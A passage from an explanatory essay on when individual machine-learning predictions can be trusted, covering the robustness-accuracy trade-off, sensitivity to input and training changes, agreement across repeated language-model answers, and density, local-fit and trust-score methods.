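The mean absolute error on the pair is therefore at least (D − B)/2. If the model predicts 48 metres for the first speed and 58 for the second, D is 10 and B is 1, so the mean error is at least 4.5 metres. For an answer-preserving change, B is 0, so if the model's two answers differ, at least one is wrong.

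A classifier's internal scores can also change without harm. In one of Vandenburgh's examples, a model has to report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1. The model calculates x + 0.3xy and answers 1 if the result is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When x is 1, changing y from 0 to 1 raises the score from 1 to 1.3, but the model's answer is always right.

### Whether accuracy and insensitivity conflict

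Training a network to resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on unaltered inputs, as the CIFAR-10 figures show. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. If it is, requiring models to give the same answer when an input changes slightly will make some of them less reliable for users whose inputs nobody has tampered with.

#### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which robustness and accuracy provably conflict. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Many weak features are each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on η when the label is +1 and on −η when it is −1.

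With 10,000 weak features, η can be as small as 0.03. A single weak feature then barely predicts the label, but the average of the 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction, the sign of the average is wrong more than 99% of the time.

In the proof, an attacked input with label +1 and a correct strong feature looks exactly like an ordinary input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. Only 5% of ordinary inputs have a wrong strong feature, and a model with 99% accuracy makes errors on 1% of ordinary inputs, so it can answer +1 on at most a fifth of that 5%. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs with a correct strong feature. These make up 95% of all attacked inputs, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 19%. The same reasoning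 holds with the labels reversed.

A model that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy both with and without the attack. More training data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because even the most accurate possible model for this task is fragile.

It is debatable whether this attack preserves the correct answer. The label stays the same by definition, because the task fixes it before the attacker acts. But the attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class, so anyone who didn't know about the attack would do best to answer with that class. Tsipras and colleagues state in their ICLR abstract that there is an inherent tension between accuracy and robustness, but in the full paper they write only that there may be one. The theorem supports the stronger wording for their task, but how closely real tasks resemble it is an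 empirical question.

#### Images with a gap between classes

Yang and colleagues think standard image collections are different. They checked four collections for r-separation, which they define as a gap of at least 2r between classes, and measured distance as the largest change to any single pixel value. The four include SVHN, the collection of house numbers mentioned earlier, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

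| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance between classes, within the training set | 0.737 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Smallest distance from a test image to another class in the training set | 0.812 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.224 |
| Usual limit on an attack | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 |

All these distances are more than twice the usual limit, excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy images in the last two datasets.

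With such a gap, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, so the label stays correct.

The task that Tsipras and colleagues built has no such gap, because its weak features follow bell curves, which extend forever, so the two classes overlap. Their theorem also requires that an attacker can move each weak feature by the full distance between the two class averages.

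Yang and colleagues admit that they measured samples, not every possible picture, and that real tasks may be much messier than curated datasets. Their classifier also requires a complete list of each class's possible members, so they have proved that a solution exists but not shown how to learn it.

Yang and colleagues' own networks fell well short of it. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 99.84% accuracy on the training pictures but only 83.51% on new ones, and the gap widened to about 50 percentage points under attack. They therefore blame the training methods. When they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, one TRADES network on SVHN improved from 91.85% to 94.10% on unaltered pictures and from 54.37% to 62.41% under attack. This suggests that at least some of the conflict between accuracy and robustness is avoidable. On CIFAR-10, however, dropout slightly lowered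 the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack.

#### The amount of data

Prach and Lampert (2024) offer an explanation that fits both sets of findings in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. A model that is both robust and accurate may exist, and a model that is only accurate may be easy to learn, but learning one that is both requires an impossibly large amount of data.

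In one artificial task, each input has a row of large numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and one very small number. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of the large numbers, and the sign of the small number always equals that label. A model can get perfect accuracy by using only the sign of the small number, but an attacker can set that number to zero with a tiny change. A robust model has to determine the label from the large numbers, and a learning algorithm can learn the arbitrary rule only by seeing each combination.

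For 1,000 training examples, Prach and Lampert use 16 large numbers. Each large number doubles the number of combinations, so 16 of them give 65,536. The training examples cover at most 1.5% of these combinations and the algorithm has to guess the rest, so its average robust accuracy is below 51%.

Real pictures are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found a similar pattern in them. They reduced images to the directions in which the pictures hardly vary, where a tiny change could erase the differences between them. Ordinary networks could still classify the images well from this information, but a robust network can't use it. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, more training data reliably improved robust performance. The networks could also fit their training data robustly, so the restrictions on their design did not limit their performance.

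The trade-off between robustness and accuracy persists in practice. Bunzel compared 90 robust models, built to resist attacks, with published results for ordinary models of the same architecture. On average, the ordinary models were more accurate on unaltered pictures by 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Among 184 comparisons, about half of them between models with only similar architectures, just two robust models were more accurate, each by 0.4 points. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

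The trade-off between the two goals varies, though. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports the effect of doubling a setting that makes unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures more frequent in training. For a large network, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 94.19% to 94.56%, but accuracy at the 8/255 limit fell from 48.27% to 46.63%. For a smaller network, both figures rose, from 92.08% to 92.77% and from 43.45% to 44.85%.

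For photographs with the usual limits, the conflict probably comes from limited data and imperfect training more than from the task itself, but an engineer choosing a model today still faces it. Where classes overlap, as when doctors use a blood test to predict who will fall ill, the conflict may remain however much data is available.

### Right answers by luck

There is also a philosophical reason to want robustness, which applies even if the varied inputs never occur. Vandenburgh argues that an accurate but fragile model can give its user true beliefs without giving knowledge. In his main example, which draws on work by DeGrave and colleagues, a hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of healthy and infected patients come from different collections, which also differ in how much space appears above the shoulders, and the model learns to use this difference.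 If the model is still usually right in practice, a doctor who believes its diagnoses will usually be right too, but partly because of where the patients happened to stand. Vandenburgh compares this to reading the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right.

He explains what is missing with the *safety condition*, which philosophers use to distinguish knowledge from lucky true belief. A belief is safe if it is also true in all similar situations in which the person would hold it. Suppose a model correctly labels a gull against a background of water. If it would still output "gull" after someone replaced the bird with a warbler, the belief that the bird is a gull is unsafe, even though it is true.

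Safety also depends on where people use the model. A model might detect Covid accurately but mistake SARS for it. Its diagnoses can be safe in a hospital with almost no SARS patients, but in a hospital with many, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because it could easily have examined a patient with SARS instead and given the same diagnosis.

Similar situations don't always produce similar inputs. Moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels but hardly changes the situation. And if a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an infected patient's, the two files would be identical even though the situations were very different. A certificate that covers a fixed distance between images therefore can't establish safety by itself.

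Computational reliabilists would reject the demand for safety because they think a suspicious feature, such as the space above the shoulders, matters only if it makes the model less accurate in use. Vandenburgh replies that people need knowledge before they can stop investigating and act. A court would not hold a bus company liable for a crash merely because it runs 80% of the city's buses, even though blaming that company would be right most of the time. The reply is persuasive for decisions about individuals, who can reasonably object to being judged on irrelevant features. It is less persuasive for a spam filter, whose owner may care only about the total number of mistakes.

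Even if one accepts the safety condition, it does not require a model to be insensitive to small changes in its input. Suppose that situations are similar when their inputs differ by at most 0.5. The model with the threshold at 6 answers 1 for an input of 6 and 0 for 5.9. The belief that the label is 1 is still safe, because the model answers 1 only for numbers from 6 upwards, where 1 is always correct. For an input of 4.8, the model correctly answers 0, and this prediction is insensitive because no change of up to 0.5 alters it. But the belief that the label is 0 is unsafe, because the model would also answer 0 for 5.2, where the correct label is 1.

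## Whether insensitive predictions are more often correct

The threshold at 6 gives a wrong but insensitive prediction for 5.2. Insensitive predictions might still be right more often than others, and the flip-rate argument partly settles this. For answer-preserving changes, let e be the mean error rate over original and changed inputs together, and d the flip rate. The flipped pairs account for at least d/2 of the mean error rate, which leaves at most e − d/2 for the other pairs, and therefore

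error rate where the answers agree ≤ (e − d/2) / (1 − d)

If e is 10%, the limit is 4.5% when d is 12% and 9.2% when d is only 2%. The limit is below e whenever e is below 50%, so for a model that is usually right, agreement is evidence that an answer is correct, but the evidence is weak if few answers flip.

Because e includes the errors on the changed inputs, insensitive predictions can be *less* often correct than average, especially if the tester searches for harmful changes. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 originals, and a tester finds changes that flip 40 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The other 60 predictions are insensitive, and 10 of them (17%) are wrong, compared with 10% for all the originals.

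### Changes to the training set

This problem does not arise when the input stays the same and the model is retrained on another sample of the same kind, because both models then have the same expected error rate. Prastalo and Jablonka's networks for the BACE molecules, which were 78% accurate and disagreed on 16.1% of the molecules, show how often matching predictions are correct in such a case. Exactly one network was wrong in each disagreement, so both must have been wrong on about 14% of the molecules and right on about 70%.

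When two of these networks agreed, they were right about 83% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 93%. Of each network's 22 percentage points of error, 14 were shared with the other network, so comparing the two could not reveal them.

#### Adding the new case

Kukar and Kononenko's retraining test makes a smaller change, adding only the new case, labelled with the model's own answer. Nicora and colleagues explain that if the predicted probability changes noticeably after retraining, the case has added information that the first model lacked, so the first model's prediction deserves less trust.

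In the running example, adding 5.5 with the label 0 moves the threshold from 6 to 6.5, and adding 6.5 with the label 1 moves it from 6 to 5.5. The threshold moves only for inputs between 4.5 and 7.5, the same inputs on which Rivest and Sloan's model would abstain. All of the wrong predictions in the example are in this range, so every prediction that passes the test is right. But the test doesn't show which predictions in the range are wrong, since 5.5 and 6.5 move the threshold equally far and only the prediction for 5.5 is wrong.

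It also depends on whether the learning algorithm can represent the correct rule. In the earlier variation where the correct label is 0 between 8 and 8.5, adding 8.2 to the training data with the model's answer, 1, as its label doesn't move the threshold, so the prediction gets a perfect score even though it is wrong.

#### Twenty-eight datasets

Bosnić and Kononenko (2010), in *Automatic selection of reliability estimates for individual regression predictions*, tested this approach on models that predict numbers. They compared nine estimates of a prediction's reliability across 224 combinations of 28 datasets and eight kinds of model. To compute the sensitivity estimates, they added an example to the training set, retrained the model, and recorded how the prediction changed. For each combination, they counted an estimate as successful if it had a statistically significant positive correlation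 with the prediction error.

The results depended heavily on the model. These are the ones that Bosnić and Kononenko single out for six of the estimates:

| What the estimate measures | Uses labels or errors near the case | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the prediction after changes to the training set | No | 54% with linear regression |
| Direction and size of the prediction's average shift after such changes | No | 82% with regression trees |
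| Variance among 50 models trained on different bootstraps | No | 46% with locally weighted regression |
| Average error on the nearest training examples, each left out in turn | Yes | 61% with random forests |
| Neighbours' average label minus the prediction | Yes | 86% with regression trees |
| Bootstrap variance combined with the absolute size of that difference | Yes | 61% with bagging |

A regression tree sorts cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average label of each group. The 82% for such trees is weaker support for sensitivity than it seems, because it concerns the *signed* error, meaning whether the prediction was too high or too low. When Bosnić and Kononenko dropped the signs and used the same shift to predict only the size of the error, the shift had the worst average result of all nine estimates. Comparing the prediction with the neighbours'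 labels also did slightly better with regression trees, and it doesn't require ten retrained models.

The dataset mattered as much as the model. On a dataset about computer processors, 81% of the pairings of an estimate with a model succeeded, but only 1% did on a dataset about brain size, which had 20 examples. Small size doesn't fully explain the low success rates, because a breast-tumour dataset with 286 examples reached only 6%.

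Bosnić and Kononenko therefore tried choosing an estimate automatically for each combination of dataset and model. They divided the labelled examples into ten parts, calculated each estimate's correlation with the errors in each part, and picked the estimate with the highest average. The chosen estimates succeeded in 73% of combinations, compared with 54% for the best single estimate. The 73% comes from only 15 of the 28 datasets because the procedure was too slow to run on all of them. A faster method, which predicted the best estimate from features of the dataset and model, reached 57% on all 28.

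The 73% is not a success rate for sensitivity either, because in nearly half of the cases the automatic procedure chose an estimate based only on the labels or errors of neighbouring examples. It chose one of the three estimates based on adding examples 20% of the time, and the bootstrap variance another 10%.

"Success" can also mean only a weak correlation. With 200 examples, a correlation of about 0.14 is statistically significant, although it accounts for only 2% of the variation in the errors. A user who wants to know which predictions to discard needs a much stronger correlation.

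### Changes to the learned distribution

One can also change what the model has learned, rather than change the training data and retrain. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) does this for *generative* classifiers, which learn how probable each combination of class and features is, and predict the class whose combination with the observed features is most probable. It measures how far these probabilities can be distorted before the prediction changes.

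In their main version, a fraction ε of the learned distribution p is replaced by any other distribution p*:

(1 − ε) · p + ε · p*

The most damaging choice of p* puts all its probability on the observed features together with the runner-up class. Let p_1 be the learned probability of the observed features with the predicted class, and p_2 their probability with the runner-up. The runner-up catches up when

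(1 − ε) · p_2 + ε = (1 − ε) · p_1

Solving for ε gives the robustness of the prediction:

ε = (p_1 − p_2) / (1 + p_1 − p_2)

Suppose there are two classes, and a patient's symptoms have a joint probability of 0.06 with the predicted class and 0.02 with the other. The model is 75% confident, and ε is about 3.8%. For a rarer set of symptoms, with joint probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002, the model is still 75% confident, but ε is only 0.4%, so a much smaller distortion could overturn the prediction.

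As the example shows, this measure depends on more than confidence. The difference p_1 − p_2 equals the probability of the observed features multiplied by the gap between the two classes' conditional probabilities. A prediction can therefore score well only if the observed features are fairly common under the model, so the measure partly reflects how familiar the case is.

Detavernier and De Bock compared this measure, and a variant that distorts each part of the model separately, with five measures of uncertainty. Two use the classifier's own probabilities, and three use ten classifiers trained on different bootstrap samples. The classifier was naive Bayes, which assumes that the features are independent within each class. The data were artificial, with three classes and 72 possible combinations of features. Training sets had 25, 50 or 100 examples, and in some experiments they came from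 a different distribution than the 1,000 test cases.

Detavernier and De Bock used each measure to rank the test cases from most to least trustworthy, then calculated the accuracy on the top part of the ranking. With 100 training examples and no distribution shift, the robustness measures were competitive with the uncertainty measures. With smaller training sets or larger shifts, the uncertainty measures performed worse, while the robustness measures continued to perform well except in the hardest setting, where their performance also dropped considerably. The robustness measures' results also varied less from one training set to another.

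This is good evidence that a fragile prediction deserves less trust when data are scarce, at least for naive Bayes on artificial data. It is less clear that insensitivity itself explains the result. With 25 examples and 72 combinations, most combinations never appear in training, so a measure that favours common features has an obvious advantage. Detavernier and De Bock say they still want to understand why the method works, and they have not yet tested it on deep networks or real classification problems.

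### Repeated and reworded questions

People who use language models often apply a simpler version of the same idea. They ask a question several times, reword it, or ask another model, and trust the answer more if it stays the same. How informative this agreement is depends on whether the errors come from random sampling, the wording of the question, or the choice of model.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. On every run, it gets the same 700 right, gives the same wrong answers to 200, and guesses at random on the other 100, so its accuracy on a single run averages 72.5%. Running every question five times and keeping only the unanimous answers removes nearly all the guesses, because five random guesses agree only once in 256 tries. But the 200 repeated errors remain, so only 78% of the unanimous answers are right, and fifty runs would give almost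 the same figure.

Rewording the questions can expose some of the settled errors. If 50 of the 200 depend on a particular phrase, removing the questions whose answers change with the wording raises accuracy on the rest to 82%. A second model may expose more. If it answers the same 700 questions correctly and repeats the first model's error on only 60 of the remaining 150, the answers they agree on are right 92% of the time. Neither check exposes the last 60 errors. Two models that learned the same misconception from the same texts, for example, will agree on it however the question is worded.

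These proportions are invented, and real ones will differ between models and subjects. A user can estimate the real ones only by checking a sample of the unanimous answers against known correct answers. But consistent errors occur in practice. For example, *Capable but Unreliable* describes agents that tend to repeat the same wrong steps.

The amount of agreement also depends on how the model's output is sampled, which has little to do with what the model knows. If an operator sets the software to always choose the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random, repeated answers will agree almost perfectly, even when they are guesses. Agreement then can't help distinguish correct answers from errors or guesses, because the sampling leaves almost no room for answers to differ.

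### Closeness to training data and local accuracy

None of these checks compares the model's answer with a correct label. Two older principles make more use of the labelled data. Under the *density principle*, a prediction is more trustworthy if the training set contains cases similar to the new one. Under the *local fit principle*, it is more trustworthy if the model was accurate on the labelled cases most similar to the new one.

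Local fit can reveal errors that sensitivity misses, if it is measured on labelled examples that the model wasn't trained on. The threshold at 6 classifies all four of its training examples correctly, so its local accuracy is perfect around every input when measured on them. Suppose an assessor obtains 100 new labelled examples, spaced 0.1 apart. The five nearest to 5.2 are the numbers from 5.0 to 5.4, and the model gets all of them wrong. Local accuracy at 5.2 is therefore zero, even though the prediction there is insensitive to input changes of up to 0.5.

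#### Patients in intensive care

Nicora and colleagues tested both principles on records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict which patients would die in hospital. The training set contained only men, while about 72% of the 3,166 test patients were women. The researchers accepted a prediction as reliable if enough of the patient's measurements lay within borders set by the training data and the forest had been accurate on similar patients. For comparison, they separately accepted predictions for which the forest had low uncertainty, calculated from its trees' probabilities.

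| | Predictions accepted | Errors among them | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and local fit | 1,424 (45%) | 0 | 8 |
| Forest's own uncertainty | 2,139 (68%) | 129 (6%) | 129 |

In all 129 errors, the forest confidently predicted survival and the patient died. Agreement among the trees cannot reveal these errors because the trees share them.

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the two methods accepted different numbers of patients. A stricter limit on uncertainty that accepted only 45% of patients might also have left fewer errors. The forest was also a poor model. Its predictions were right for 2,689 patients, one more than if it had predicted survival for everybody. Where a model nearly always predicts survival, high local accuracy mostly means that similar patients survived. That would explain why only 8 of the 478 patients who died were in the accepted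 group. The method found a large group at very low risk but helped little with those likely to die.

It is also surprising that the forest identified all eight of those deaths when it identified only 31 of the 478 overall. A result this clean from one dataset needs to be replicated. Nicora and colleagues found a similar ordering on artificial data, where they shifted one class away from where it was in training. By the forest's uncertainty measure, most of the misclassified shifted points counted as reliable, whereas density and local fit separated good predictions from bad ones more clearly.

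*Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability* (Correia, Paredes and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for estimating the reliability of individual predictions. It tested them on a single task, predicting from laboratory results whether patients at an Indonesian hospital needed inpatient care, using a logistic regression model with 73% accuracy. Among the predictions each method rated most reliable, error rates were generally lower for methods that combined density with local fit than for methods that used only one principle.

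Correia and colleagues divided the benchmark's 442 test cases into ten intervals of reliability, an average of only 44 per interval. Four errors in 44 cases are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The combined approach they describe, by Henriques and colleagues, checks for similar training cases, compares the prediction with their labels, and checks whether the model gives consistent answers to nearby inputs. Because the last check tests for insensitivity, the approach's success doesn't show that density and local fit make measuring sensitivity unnecessary.

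#### A score that measures all three

Schulam and Saria showed that these signals are mathematically related. Their method, Resampling Uncertainty Estimation, estimates how much a prediction would vary if the model had been trained on other bootstraps, but without any retraining. It uses the slope and curvature of the loss to work out approximately how the parameters would have changed. For common types of loss and a large training set, the resulting uncertainty is roughly

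variance of the prediction at x ≈ Σ r_i² · k(x, x_i)

Here r_i is the model's error on training example i, and k(x, x_i) measures how similar that example is to x according to the model. Large errors on similar examples increase the variance, consistent with the local fit principle. The similarity measure also gives more weight to directions in which the training data barely constrain the parameters, which is a form of the density principle. So sensitivity to the training set can tell us about local accuracy, even without a label for x.

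Schulam and Saria tested the score with a small neural network on eight regression datasets. They measured the probability that a prediction with a large error received a higher uncertainty score than one with a small error, so 50% is chance. Their score beat one based only on density for most datasets and most definitions of a large error. On data from a power plant, however, every method stayed below 56%. Retraining on other samples would change the predictions on this dataset, but the size of the change barely helps identify which predictions are wrong.

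#### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use the training labels more directly. After removing outliers from each class, they calculate

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

A score above 1 means that the predicted class is the nearest one, so the score in effect compares the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The score identified right and wrong predictions better than the model's own confidence did on five benchmark datasets with relatively few features, and with three kinds of model. The advantage shrank as the model became more accurate. It was small or absent on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 images, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative.

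The running example shows that a second opinion can fail when it draws on the same data. With no outliers removed, the wrong prediction for 5.2 gets a trust score of 2.3/0.7, or about 3.3, because the example at 4.5 is much closer than the one at 7.5. The correct prediction for 6.2 gets only 1.7/1.3, or about 1.3. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on these four examples also switches from 0 to 1 at 6, so it makes the same mistakes as the threshold model.

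Jiang and colleagues' theorem has a related limit. Under certain conditions, a high trust score means the model probably agrees with the *Bayes-optimal* classifier, which always picks the most probable class. But if the classes overlap, even that classifier is often wrong.

### When sensitivity adds information

Measuring sensitivity is most useful when labels are scarce or the model is close to guessing. It can show that four examples don't determine the answer for 5.5, or that a language model has no settled answer to a question, even if nobody knows the correct answer. Fresh labelled cases are better for finding errors that remain after retraining, rewording and repetition, but only if some of them resemble the new case.

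Of the nine estimates that Bosnić and Kononenko compared, the best on average combined the two kinds of evidence, using both the variance across bootstraps and the difference between a prediction and its neighbours' labels. It did better than either measure alone, which suggests that each contained information the other lacked.

They then tried all nine estimates on 1,035 breast-cancer patients in Ljubljana, for whom a model predicted when the disease might return after surgery. Both automatic procedures chose the combined estimate, the only one with a significant positive correlation with the error. That correlation was 0.071, so the estimate accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in the errors, which is far too little for a doctor to use in deciding which forecasts to distrust.
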